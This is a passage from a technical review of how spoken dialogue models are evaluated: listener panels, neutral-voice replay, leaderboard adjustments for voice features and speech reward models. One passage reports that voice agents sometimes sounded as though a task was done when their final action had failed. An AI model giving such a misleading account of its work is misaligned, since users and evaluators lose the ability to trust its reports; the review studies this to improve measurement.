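The panel that read the answers and the panel that heard them agreed on 53 of 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Part of the disagreement is noise, so this result doesn't show that hearing an answer overturns half of all preferences. Two panels of nine people would often pick different winners even if both were reading, particularly when the answers are nearly equal, because a lead of a single point counts as a win.

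Broukhim and colleagues measured this noise on 30 of the prompts by randomly splitting each panel in half 400 times. The two halves of a panel agreed on the winner 54% of the time for readers and 56% for listeners, about as often as readers agreed with listeners.

Half-panels are noisier than full ones, so the fair comparison is somewhat higher. If the gaps between answers roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, two panels whose gaps have correlation $\rho$ pick the same winner with probability

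$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Estimating from the half-panels, with the usual correction for doubling the number of raters, gives $\rho \approx 0.28$. Panels that differ only by chance would then be expected to agree 59% of the time. The observed agreement is 53%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is compatible with listening having no effect.

But the 30 prompts were harder to rate reliably than the full set, so 59% is probably too low a benchmark. Using the reliabilities for all 100 prompts (0.81 and 0.74) gives $\rho \approx 0.77$ and an expected agreement of 78%, far above 53%. This benchmark is too high, because those reliabilities also reflect differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. The true benchmark lies between 59% and 78%, and the count of 53 cannot show how many preferences listening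 changed.

Broukhim and colleagues also modelled the gap between the two answers on every trial, which gave firmer evidence that hearing the answers changed some judgements. Hearing did not favour either answer overall, but its effect varied from prompt to prompt by more than noise among raters would explain, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Agreement between the panels also rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner in both.

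The winner changed for 68% of the 40 prompts that make sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Noise can push the reversal rate towards 50% but not past it, so 68% hints at a real effect. The evidence is thin, since 68% is only about 27 prompts in one of several subgroups. If the effect is real, it may have arisen because listeners had to read the earlier conversation and then hear the answer. Playing the earlier turns aloud would test this and would be more realistic for spoken dialogue.

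### Phrasing and length stay in play

The idea that speech calls for different wording predates current spoken dialogue models. In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 80 prompts, and annotators both read the answers and heard them from a commercial speech service. On a scale from 0 to 2, ratings for relevance, helpfulness and correctness were nearly the same in both formats. Ratings for length fell from 1.70 when read to 1.44 when heard, for amount of information from 1.72 to 1.59, and for ease of understanding from 1.84 to 1.77. Most of the low marks for length and information were given because the answers were too long or contained too much information.

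They then had annotators choose between answers in about 20,000 pairs, which the annotators heard but could not see, and used the choices to train two text models, OLMo and Falcon. Training, combined with a prompt containing examples of good spoken answers, cut OLMo's average answer from 211 words to 96 and lengthened Falcon's from 45 to 51. Listeners preferred both trained models to the untrained versions. The models produced only text, so the gains came from the wording rather than the delivery.

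Replaying replies in a neutral voice does not ensure that they are judged on substance, because pleasant wording, like a pleasant voice, can earn credit that the information does not deserve. Annotators often praised the trained Falcon's follow-up questions, such as an offer to say more about the topic. Cho and colleagues report that the model sometimes skipped the answer and went straight to the follow-up question. The warm reply about warfarin might open with "I'm so glad you asked", and replay in a neutral voice would keep those words. An AI judge that favors richer wording would also reward them.

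### No voice is neutral for every text

A shared voice may still suit one text better than the other. According to Bamgbose and colleagues, good speech requires, among other things, correct pronunciation of rare words, names and loanwords, well-placed pauses, and a slower pace for complex material. If the synthetic voice mispronounces drug names, the reply that names the drugs will score lower, while the one that says "your medication" will be unaffected. A level voice may suit a list of opening hours but make "I'm so sorry about your dog" sound insincere. Because $C$ is defined as the score in the neutral voice, these effects all count as content.

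Broukhim and colleagues tested the choice of voice by repeating 30 prompts in three more voices. The table gives the average rating gap in pairs with a declared preference, the rating points associated with each additional standard deviation of answer length, and the reliability of the panel average.

| Version | Words per minute | Pitch variation (main voice = 1) | Gap | Length effect | Reliability |
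|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | | 41.4 | 5.3 | 0.61 |
| Kokoro, main voice | 158 | 1.00 | 29.3 | 4.7 | 0.78 |
| Kokoro, male voice | 144 | 1.47 | 28.1 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| Chatterbox | 200 | 1.90 | 36.7 | 6.7 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-TTS, Serena | 131 | 1.08 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 0.64 |

Longer answers gained more credit in some voices than in others, and the difference was statistically significant. They gained most in the fastest voice, perhaps because they took less time to hear. That explanation is a guess, since there were only four voices and they differ in much besides speed. Whatever the reason, labels collected with Chatterbox as the neutral voice will tend to favour longer answers more than labels collected with the male Kokoro voice.

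Chatterbox, the most expressive voice, also brought the gap behind a preference closer to the readers' figure, but its difference from the main voice could be chance. Listeners rated Serena's sound quality 18.5 points below the main voice's, and the panel that heard Serena was less reliable. A poor neutral voice may therefore hide real differences between replies as well as irrelevant ones.

The obvious fix is to use several voices, changing the voice from trial to trial but using the same one for both replies within a trial. Girard and colleagues recommend testing many voices per system for a related reason: listeners' preferences varied about three-quarters as much between the voices of a single text-to-speech system as between systems. If one reply's lead over the other varies across voices with standard deviation $s$, the average over $m$ randomly chosen voices has a standard error of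 $s/\sqrt{m}$ from this source, so using eight voices instead of one cuts the error by nearly two-thirds. Averaging does not help with a problem that all the voices share, such as sounding flat in a reply that calls for sympathy.

### Tone and faults that disappear

Suppose two models give the news of a tumour in the same words, one soberly and one brightly, and listeners prefer the sober version 90% of the time. In the neutral voice the two recordings are identical, so the vote must be about even. The delivery effect is 40 points, and the sober model deserves all of them. But the calculation measures only how much delivery changed the vote, and someone still has to listen to the original recordings to decide whether it should have. Replay also can't be used to judge requests for a particular delivery, such as a whispered bedtime story, because the neutral voice removes what the user asked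 for.

Resynthesizing a reply from the model's text in a neutral voice hides clicks, clipped endings, garbled names and misspoken doses, just as a transcript does. It may mislead more than a transcript, because a listener who has heard a clean recording has little reason to suspect that the user heard something else. Names and numbers in the original audio therefore still need a separate check.

### The missing training run

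Nobody appears to have published a training run that replays a spoken dialogue model's replies in a neutral voice and uses the resulting preferences as a reward.

The closest precedents each lack part of this method. Cho and colleagues trained on choices made by ear, but their models produced text, so there was no original delivery to remove. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated the same choices into Japanese and used them, with other data, to train a model that takes in speech but still answers in text. Lu and colleagues trained a reward model partly on dialogues with matched synthetic voices, but no listener chose the winners, and they have not yet trained a dialogue model with its scores.

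*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* reports training on spoken dialogue. It uses pairs of replies with identical words, along with content pairs that a text model judged from the written replies. Judging the text takes less work than resynthesizing the speech, but it cannot detect that an answer is tiring to listen to.

Human listening is slow, but AI models could make the experiment practical. In the study by Broukhim and colleagues, three AI models' ratings of the neutral clips had correlations of 0.70 to 0.72 with the human averages. A direct test could train two copies of one spoken dialogue model, one on preferences between the original recordings and the other on preferences between neutral versions, and then compare how often each answers correctly. In the second copy, the preferences should affect only the text tokens, since the raters had not heard the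 model's own speech.

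## Adjusting listener votes for voice features

Replaying replies in a neutral voice requires new audio and new listeners. A developer who already has thousands of votes on the original recordings can instead measure the voice features of each reply and estimate how much differences in those features affected the votes. Adjusting the ranking for these effects gives an estimate of how the models would compare if their replies were equal on the measured features.

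### Voice features in the Bradley-Terry formula

On a leaderboard, the Bradley-Terry model gives each dialogue model $m$ a single strength, $\beta_m$. The adjusted version adds the weighted differences between the two replies:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(\phi_{A,k} - \phi_{B,k})\Big)$$

Here $\phi_{A,k}$ is feature $k$ of A's reply in this comparison, such as its loudness or pitch variation, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight. A logistic regression estimates the strengths and weights together from the votes.

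Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and A's replies have on average one standard deviation more pitch variation than B's. If the regression gives pitch variation a weight of 0.6 per standard deviation, it accounts for more than the whole lead. A's adjusted strength is 0.19 below B's, and with equal pitch variation A would win about 45% of the votes.

The same formula is used in sport, where the extra feature is playing at home. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, simulated contests with a home advantage and fitted the model to the results with and without that feature. Without it, the estimated strengths contained an error that did not shrink as the number of competitors grew.

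### Style control for written answers

Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from two anonymous chatbots, adopted this kind of adjustment in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes controlling for answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their total, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

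Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, which means that an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. Lists had a weight of 0.031, which rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Voice features probably overlap in the same way. If lively voices are also louder and a developer measures only loudness, the weight for loudness will include some of the effect of liveliness.

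The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The website's operators later adjusted for features closer to vocal warmth. For Arena's *Sentiment Control*, they had an AI model label the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and they counted emojis. Expressive models such as Grok-3 fell in the adjusted ranking, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

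### What Voice Showdown adjusts for

Scale AI, a training-data company, runs a chat application where people can talk to models from many developers. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) explains how the company ranks text models from users' votes, and *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to speech. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the application plays two anonymous replies, one from the model the user has been talking to and one from a rival. The user must listen to at least three seconds of each before picking a winner or declaring a tie. A transcript of each reply also appears on the screen, but users can vote once they have formed an impression of each voice, before hearing most answers in full.

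The researchers removed some differences in delivery before the vote. The user's current model switched to another of its voices so that she could not recognise it. Both voices had the same gender, and both replies started at the same time. The ranking then pooled the votes for all of a model's voices into one strength score.

For speech-to-speech models, the regression adjusts for four features, none of them acoustic. The baseline ranking adjusts for which reply came first and which came from the user's current model. The style-controlled ranking also adjusts for differences in token count and in Markdown, the markup for on-screen headings and lists. Gosai and colleagues analyse background noise only in the users' recordings, not in the replies. A model that wins votes with a warm or lively voice therefore keeps that advantage in both rankings.

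The scores below are from 18 March 2026, in Elo points, which are a rescaling of the Bradley-Terry strengths.

| Model | Baseline rank | Baseline score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio | 1 (tied) | 1060 | 1075 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 1 (tied) | 1059 | 1102 |
| Grok Voice | 3 (tied) | 1024 | 1093 |
| Qwen 3 Omni | 3 (tied) | 1000 | 1000 |
| GPT Realtime | 5 | 962 | 1015 |
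| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 6 | 920 | 973 |

GPT-4o Audio went from level with Gemini to 27 points ahead of it, and Grok Voice moved up to a close second. The uncertainty ranges of GPT-4o Audio and Grok Voice overlap, so either could be stronger. The other five models all gained because Scale fixes Qwen's score at 1000 and measures the other scores against it. Users tended to prefer longer replies, and Gosai and colleagues attribute the gains to response length, which suggests that Qwen's long replies had been raising its score. Markdown had a weight of 0.07, compared with 0.31 in a parallel test with text replies. Markdown is inaudible, so even the smaller weight suggests that some users were voting partly on the transcript.

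### Why listeners rejected the losing reply

After each speech-to-speech vote, users could tick one or more of three problems with the losing model: it misheard them, its answer was insufficient, or it sounded worse. The first two are content failures, since a model that mishears a question usually answers a different question.

Mishearing accounted for 51% of the failures of GPT Realtime 1.5, whereas Qwen 3 Omni and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio failed mainly because of how they sounded. Grok Voice's failures were spread evenly across the different reasons. Insufficient answers made up 23% of failures on the first turn of a conversation and 43% from the eleventh turn onwards. Mishearing was the most common complaint for prompts shorter than 10 seconds, at 38%, while the answer itself was the most common complaint for prompts longer than 40 seconds, at 31%.

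The ranking does not use these reasons. They are better evidence of where a model needs work than of what decided a vote. A listener won over by one voice may sincerely tick "insufficient" for the other reply, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students did not notice what had influenced their ratings. Discarding only the votes in which the sole complaint was about sound could therefore leave in other votes that the voice decided.

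### When a model has only one voice

A developer could add a measure of warmth to Scale's regression, but only if warmth varies within models. Suppose that each model $m$ always speaks with the same warmth, $w_m$. Then

$$\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(w_A - w_B) = (\beta_A + \gamma w_A) - (\beta_B + \gamma w_B)$$

and the votes carry information only about the sums $\beta_m + \gamma w_m$. If A is always exactly one unit warmer than B and wins 60% of the votes, a weight of 0.6 with A weaker by 0.19 fits perfectly. So does a weight of zero with A stronger by 0.41, and so does a weight of 1 with A weaker by 0.59. Collecting a million more votes would not help to choose among them. Yan gives the general condition for a unique answer, which is that the columns of data for competitors and features must be linearly independent, and uses a fixed attribute of each competitor as the example that fails.

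An analyst can still get an answer by adding an assumption. *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) handles fixed features by requiring the strengths to be uncorrelated with them. With two models of different warmth, this assumption attributes the entire gap to warmth and treats the models as equally strong. With more models, it attributes to warmth everything that a linear relationship with warmth can explain. That is reasonable for some purposes, but if the companies with the best models also make the warmest voices, the adjustment will remove credit for the quality of the models as well as for their voices.

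The better solution is to have each model speak in several ways. Scale's data already contain some of this variation, because the application chooses a voice independently of what the user asked. In the leaderboard announcement, also titled *Voice Showdown*, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) report that one model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. Part of any such gap is luck, but one this large suggests that voice affects votes. For a model with a single voice, neutral-voice resynthesis can create the missing variation.

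Tone changes that a model makes on its own are less useful. If the model sounds livelier on easy questions, which it also answers better, the weight for liveliness will include some of the effect of correct answers.

Girard and colleagues applied the acoustic version of the analysis to their customer-service recordings, which had eight voices for each text-to-speech system. They added seven features of timing, pitch and emphasis to a Bradley-Terry regression. Because the regression also included a strength for each system, the features could explain only differences among clips from the same system. Listeners more often wanted to talk to the agent that spoke faster, paused less between clauses, varied its pitch more and ended on a more sharply falling pitch. Removing the system strengths gave similar results. These are correlations, so a faster voice may have won because of some other quality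 that came with its speed.

The choice of features matters. Girard and colleagues also tried three automatic naturalness scores, and none reliably predicted which agent people would rather talk to. A leaderboard that adjusted for one of those scores could appear to have removed the effect of delivery while leaving most of it in place. Adding every available acoustic measurement creates a different problem. To get a unique answer with very many features, *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) has to assume that only some of them affect the outcome.

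### Credit that the adjustment takes away

A regression weight estimates how much a feature affected the votes, not whether it should have. Adjusting for loudness is easy to defend, but callers may reasonably prefer an agent with fewer pauses because they spend less time waiting. If a company fixes its agent's hesitations and the leaderboard adjusts for pauses, the improvement won't raise its score. LMSYS recognised a similar problem in text, where working through a question step by step can make an answer both longer and better.

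Adjusting votes is especially likely to remove deserved credit for tone that suits the situation. Suppose the clinic's voice assistant has good test results to read out 80% of the time, instead of half. If a cheerful voice adds a point on good news and subtracts one on bad, it raises the score by 0.6 on average. An assistant that is cheerful about good news and neutral about bad news scores an average of 0.8 points higher than one that is always neutral, and the whole difference is deserved. Adjusting with a weight of 0.6 subtracts 0.6 points from each cheerful reply, or 0.48 on average, which leaves a difference of only 0.32.

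Arena found a similar mixture in its votes on text. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Separate weights for different kinds of request would represent this better. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to an unadjusted ranking for search in August 2025 after noticing that style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

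Weights from text may not carry over to speech either. Scale AI found that text users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because the wait suggested careful thought. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports that speech models that started speaking sooner generally ranked higher after live conversations.

### Use in leaderboards and in reward models

A leaderboard operator can publish the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side, as Scale does for length and formatting, so readers can see which positions depend on the adjustment. The method takes little work because LMArena's open-source package, *Arena-Rank*, already handles extra features. A team with recordings and votes mainly needs to measure the voice features.

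Adjusting votes for voice features, like replay in a neutral voice, cannot make up for voters who do not know the facts. Artificial Analysis found that the model people most liked talking to, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed 74.6% of its tasks, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7%. Some conversations sounded as though the agent had done what the user asked when its final action had failed, so a leaderboard needs to measure task success separately.

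A reward model scores individual replies, so the strength of each dialogue model has to give way to a score for each reply's words:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(r(x, w_A) - r(x, w_B) + \sum_k \gamma_k\,(\phi_{A,k} - \phi_{B,k})\Big)$$

After fitting this, the developer drops the voice terms and uses $r$ alone. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) did the same for an AI judge of written answers. It fitted the effect of length, then predicted each preference with the difference in length set to zero. The correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

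The voice terms change how much each vote shifts the content score $r$. In the two-drug example, the warm voice was worth 2.5 points. Suppose $r$ starts out equal for the two answers. Without the voice terms, a vote for the warm, wrong answer produces a gradient of 0.5 on the difference between the content scores, in that answer's favor. With them, the gradient falls to 0.08 because the voice already explains the vote. A vote for the flat, correct answer is then unexpected, so it produces a gradient of 0.92 in the other direction.

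This adjustment works only if $r$ has no access to the audio. With audio, $r$ can learn the voice features, and the identification problem returns, because adding $c\,\phi$ to $r$ and subtracting $c$ from $\gamma$ leaves every prediction unchanged. A transcript can also carry information about the voice. If warm voices usually come with phrases like "I'm so glad you asked", $r$ may reward the phrase when listeners were responding to the voice. The training data should therefore include the same texts in several voices, assigned at random, with the features measured for every clip. The resulting score would ignore delivery, so whether the tone fits the situation would need a separate score.

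## Reward models that score several aspects of speech

Adjusting votes for voice features yields a content score that excludes delivery, so a developer still needs another score for tone. Several research groups have built models that return more than one score or verdict for a spoken reply. As with human raters, giving the scores different names does not guarantee that they measure different things. If the model that scores content has access to the voice, the separation depends on that model's instructions and training examples.

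### Several questions about one recording

The easiest method is to give an existing audio model separate prompts for different aspects of speech, which requires no training data. Manakul and colleagues reached their rank correlation of 0.91 this way, with the AudioJudge ensemble. The ensemble sends the user's instruction and both spoken replies to the same audio model three times, with a different prompt for each judge. The lexical judge compares accuracy, completeness, organisation and language. The paralinguistic judge compares tone, rhythm, expressiveness and any accent the user requested. The speech-quality judge compares clarity, fluency, pronunciation and freedom from distortion. Each judge picks a winner or declares a tie, and the majority decides.

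The lexical judge hears the audio, but its prompt tells it to "Pretend you are evaluating written transcripts rather than audio". Some evidence suggests that a similar instruction works. Manakul and colleagues took written chatbot answers that people had already compared as text and converted them to speech, using voices drawn at random from a set of 12. GPT-4o-Audio matched the human verdicts 57.3% of the time when it received the text and 55.6% when it received the audio. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 56.8% and 56.1%. The voices therefore reduced agreement only slightly on average. But all 12 were good voices from one text-to-speech program, and spoken dialogue models differ much more in how they sound.

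A judge can score delivery separately from content and still measure delivery badly. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o-Audio picked the faster of two clips only 46.9% of the time, which is no better than guessing, while people were right 77.8% of the time.

Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SageLM*, trained an audio model to compare spoken replies on one aspect at a time. SageLM receives the user's request as text, two spoken replies and the name of the aspect. It returns a winner or a tie, with a written explanation. Four of the aspects concern content: truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The fifth is whether the voice matches the emotion, gender or cartoon character that the user requested or implied. SageLM has no rule for combining the five verdicts. It also cannot detect that a user sounded upset, because it receives the request as text.

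SDiaReward, Lu and colleagues' reward model, works similarly but returns a number for each dialogue. It receives the conversation as speech with transcripts, along with a prompt that names one of two criteria. One criterion covers whether the dialogue sounds natural and coherent, the other covers whether it seems spontaneous or scripted, and neither covers whether an answer is true.

Other models were built to score delivery alone. GSRM, developed at Meta by Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), writes an analysis of a recording, then rates its expressive intensity, expressive correctness, intonation, breaths and fillers, mispronunciation and pacing, and finally its overall human-likeness. Expressive correctness means that the emotion suits the context, so this rating covers fit as well as sound. UniSRM also scores speech quality, not answers. A developer could use either model for the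 delivery score and get the content score from another source.

Shen and colleagues added content ratings to GSRM, including contextual awareness, spontaneity and complexity of language. They used transcripts to train it on these ratings, which kept the voice out of the training labels. But when they used GSRM to train a dialogue model, they gave GSRM both the recording and the transcript, so the voice could have affected its content ratings.

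### Acoustic measurements in writing

*Dimension-First Evaluation of Speech-to-Speech Models with Structured Acoustic Cues* (Chandra, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a judge that uses a text model to evaluate spoken replies. The model receives a written description of each reply instead of the recording. A speech recogniser supplies the transcript, and other programs supply emotion scores, similarity to 16 accents, four estimates of audio quality, and measurements of pitch, loudness and speed. One description, for example, lists the emotion as entirely neutral, the average pitch as 139 Hz and the speed as 170 words per minute. The model compares two replies on content, voice quality and paralinguistics. On each aspect, it picks the better reply or answers "both good" or "both bad".

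Written acoustic measurements seem to help models judge speech. Shen and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the naturalness of recordings, with five rated examples to guide it. Its ratings had a correlation of −0.05 with human ratings on one dataset and 0.14 on another. When the same model received written measurements and no audio, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.19, which are still low. TRACE also costs less than judging from audio. With GPT-4o as the text model, it judged the SpeakBench pairs for $4.16, compared with $12.53 for a judge that received the audio.

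Chandra and colleagues compared TRACE's verdicts with the human labels they had collected separately for each aspect. The table shows the percentage that matched, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the underlying model throughout.

| Judge | SpeakBench, content | SpeakBench, paralinguistics | SpeakBench, overall | S2S-Arena, content | S2S-Arena, paralinguistics | S2S-Arena, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
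| Audio | 62.5 | 21.4 | 61.1 | 58.9 | 37.7 | 47.5 |
| Transcript only | 60.4 | 29.8 | 62.7 | 57.0 | 35.4 | 45.9 |
| TRACE | 63.2 | 39.6 | 68.6 | 58.0 | 48.1 | 57.0 |

A judge that always answered "both bad" would match 77% of the paralinguistic labels on SpeakBench, 55% of those on S2S-Arena, and 58% of the overall labels on S2S-Arena. TRACE scores below all three figures. Because one answer is so common, they are better baselines than the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four possible answers. A constant answer would be useless for choosing between replies, however, so the pairs that had a winner are more informative. On S2S-Arena, TRACE picked the right winner in 73.5% of those pairs, compared with 86.7% for the audio judge. TRACE's overall lead came from the pairs in which both replies were bad, where it wrongly named a winner 48.6% of the time and the audio judge did so 70.7%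 of the time.

TRACE's text model receives the acoustic measurements when it compares the words of two replies, so the voice can affect its content verdict. In one example, the user asked for the alphabet in the voice of a film-trailer narrator, and the human annotator found the words of both replies good. Given only the transcripts, the text model preferred the words of the robotic reply. When it also had the acoustic measurements, it preferred the words of the reply with the better voice. This single reversal could be chance, since the text model's answers vary from run to run, but the measurements may well have influenced the verdict.

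A developer could rule this out by asking for the content verdict in a separate request that contains only the transcripts. The table suggests that this would lower accuracy on content by one to three points. Chandra and colleagues attribute variation of about three points to chance, so there may be no real loss.

The voice can affect a score based on a transcript if a speech recogniser produced the transcript. Ge and colleagues describe an answer about coping with stress that the dialogue model Kimi-Audio spoke in a hoarse voice. The recogniser garbled the answer, and GPT-4o, working from the transcripts, preferred a competing one. Human listeners understood the hoarse answer and judged the pair correctly. Scoring the dialogue model's own text output would avoid this problem.

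### Votes, rules and a single scale

A correct verdict on content can still be overridden when a developer combines it with other verdicts. In the AudioJudge ensemble, two of the three judges assess delivery. If the lexical judge picks the correct answer about warfarin, spoken flatly, and the other two pick the false one, spoken warmly, the false answer wins by two votes to one.

TRACE combines its verdicts using a different fixed rule for each dataset. On SpeakBench, the answer with better content wins, and ties are broken first by paralinguistics and then by voice quality. Under this rule, a correct answer with flat delivery beats an incorrect, expressive one whenever the content verdict is right.

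The rule is stricter on S2S-Arena, where many replies had an unacceptable tone. To win, a reply must be acceptable on both content and paralinguistics. The rule treats a reply that loses on either aspect as unacceptable on that aspect, even though a good reply can lose to a better one. If the flat, correct answer wins on content and the warm, false one wins on paralinguistics, the overall verdict is "both bad". The false answer doesn't win, but the correct answer gets no credit either, and a developer would get no preference pair from the comparison.

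Both rules predicted the human annotators' overall labels better than a majority vote over the same three verdicts. Agreement rose from 66.5% to 68.6% on SpeakBench and from 40.4% to 57.0% on S2S-Arena. But the researchers designed each rule around what its dataset was meant to reward, so new kinds of prompts may not show the same gain.

WavReward, from Ji and colleagues, scores content and delivery on a single scale that puts content first. It takes a recording of the user's turn and one reply, writes out its reasoning, and gives a 1 if the content fails, a 3 if the content is acceptable but the delivery doesn't fit, or a 5 if both are right. A developer can therefore tell which aspect failed. However, a wrong answer gets a 1 whatever its tone, and an adequate answer gets the same score as an excellent one if both have a fitting voice.

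### What the training pairs teach

A reward model can learn only a preference about delivery from a label that compares two replies with the same words but different sound. If only the words differ, it can learn only a preference about wording, which may or may not include correctness. The table shows which kinds of pairs the trained models learned from.

| Training examples | Words | Sound | Preference taught |
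|---|---|---|---|
| SageLM, rated text answers turned into speech | Differ in quality | One of seven speech programs | Content |
| SageLM, reading a text aloud | Same | Right or wrong emotion, gender or character | Requested delivery |
| SDiaReward, human and synthetic speech | Same | Human or synthetic | Human-sounding delivery |
| SDiaReward, written and conversational style | Similar meaning, different style | Same speech settings | Conversational wording |
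| WavReward, replies scored 5 and 3 | Relevant in both | Fitting or unfitting | Fitting delivery |
| WavReward, replies scored 5 and 1 | Relevant or irrelevant | Varies | Relevance |

SageLM's content examples are the best designed for separating content from delivery. Its dataset, SpeechFeedback, contains 324,774 instances, and the training set has 316,544 content examples and 4,270 delivery examples. The content examples began as written answers that GPT-4 had scored for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Ge and colleagues turned the answers into speech with seven text-to-speech programs and discarded clips that a speech recogniser transcribed with too many errors. Because GPT-4 scored the answers before they were turned into speech, the voices could not have influenced the labels. If the choice of voice was also unrelated to the quality of the answer, training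 would not have taught SageLM to prefer one voice over another when judging truthfulness.

It may still have such a preference, because the audio model it was built on had already learned from other data. The paper does not report the direct test, which would be to voice the same answers differently and see whether the truthfulness verdicts change. It reports that SageLM reached 82.79% agreement with human verdicts on the four content aspects, counting half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie, while GPT-4o reached 75.37% from transcripts. This difference does not show that audio helps in judging content, because SageLM had trained on hundreds of thousands of labels of the same kind as those in the test and GPT-4o had not. A text model trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

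SageLM's verdicts on delivery were right in 96% of tests of a requested emotion and 99% of tests of a requested gender. These tests are easier than judging whether a sober voice suits a diagnosis. Training on content alone had made the delivery verdicts worse, and a second training stage that included delivery examples reversed the decline.

SDiaReward learned from 11,630 pairs, and none of them taught it to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Lu and colleagues trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss and an extra term:

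$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r^+ - r^-)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(r^+ + r^-)^2\big]$$

Here $r^+$ is the score of the preferred dialogue, $r^-$ is the score of the other, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term. Scores of 6 and 4 fit a preference as well as scores of 1 and −1, but the extra term is 100 for the first pair and zero for the second. The term therefore stops the scores from drifting upwards together. The average score of the preferred dialogues was 5.03 without the term and 0.32 with it. The term does not separate content from delivery, because a difference in either can produce the gap between $r^+$ and $r^-$.

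Scores were also not comparable across kinds of recording. Preferred dialogues from YouTube scored around 0.8, while the median for preferred studio recordings was about −0.24. A developer who compared raw scores could mistake a difference in recording type for a difference in dialogue quality.

The researchers tested SDiaReward on ESDR-Bench, a benchmark they drew from held-out pairs and balanced by source. The larger version was right on 96.6% of pairs with the same words, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 51.1% for GPT-4o Audio. On pairs that contrasted written and conversational style, Gemini was slightly ahead, by 98.8% to 97.2%. SageLM was right on only 50.6% of the whole benchmark, about the same as guessing. SageLM had learned to check for a requested emotion or character, while SDiaReward had learned to prefer human recordings, so a good "delivery" score on one model's test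 is little evidence of a good score on the other's.

SDiaReward matched the benchmark's labels more often than people did. In a check of 20 randomly chosen pairs, human raters agreed with the label 76.7% of the time. The labels follow from how the researchers built the pairs, and SDiaReward may have learned to recognise human recordings rather than to predict which version listeners like. In its favour, it scored the human recording higher in 91% to 98% of pairs when the synthetic version came from one of three unfamiliar speech programs. A fake-audio detector scored only 39% on one of those programs, so SDiaReward was not relying on that detector's cues alone. But a spoken dialogue model's replies are all synthetic, so a developer needs to know which of two synthetic deliveries is better, and pairs that include a human recording do not test that.

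To train WavReward, Ji and colleagues built ChatReward-30K, a set of about 30,000 short exchanges. GPT-4 wrote three replies to each user turn: a relevant one to be spoken in a fitting voice, a relevant one to be spoken in an unfitting voice, and an irrelevant one. Speech programs voiced them, and five people checked the results. WavReward correctly scored 90.8% of the test items about content, 74.3% of those in which it had to infer a suitable tone from the situation, and 80.8% of 120 recordings of real conversations with two dialogue models.

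Shen and colleagues trained GSRM on human ratings of 6,579 synthetic dialogues, with about seven raters per recording. The dialogues differed in both words and sound, so a likeable answer may have raised some ratings of how natural it sounded. To teach the model to justify its scores, they measured the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel and had GPT-4o write explanations linking these measurements to the human ratings. Leaving out pitch hurt GSRM most, and leaving out loudness had less effect.

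GSRM's scores had a correlation of 0.465 with the average human rating on recordings from a dialogue model absent from its training data. The researchers compare this with a human ceiling of 0.532, which is the correlation between two halves of the panel of raters. The full panel's average is less noisy than either half's, and the standard correction implies that a perfect predictor would have a correlation of about 0.83 with it. GSRM is therefore much further from the ceiling than the researchers' comparison suggests.

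Training with GSRM's combined ratings as the reward still made a dialogue model sound more natural. The model beat its earlier version on naturalness in 82% of human comparisons and lost in 12%. The comparisons covered tone, pacing, intonation and naturalness, but not whether the accuracy of the answers had changed.

### Agreement with listeners and separation

Developers often validate a judge by how well it predicts human listeners' overall preferences. High accuracy doesn't show that the judge separates delivery from content, because the voice may influence listeners' opinions of the content, and a judge that predicts their preferences accurately will reproduce that influence.

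In the two-drug example, listeners pick the warm, false answer 62% of the time. A judge that always picks that answer therefore agrees with a randomly chosen listener 62% of the time, compared with 38% for a judge that always picks the correct answer. A developer who selects judges by their agreement with listeners would keep the judge that picks the false answer.

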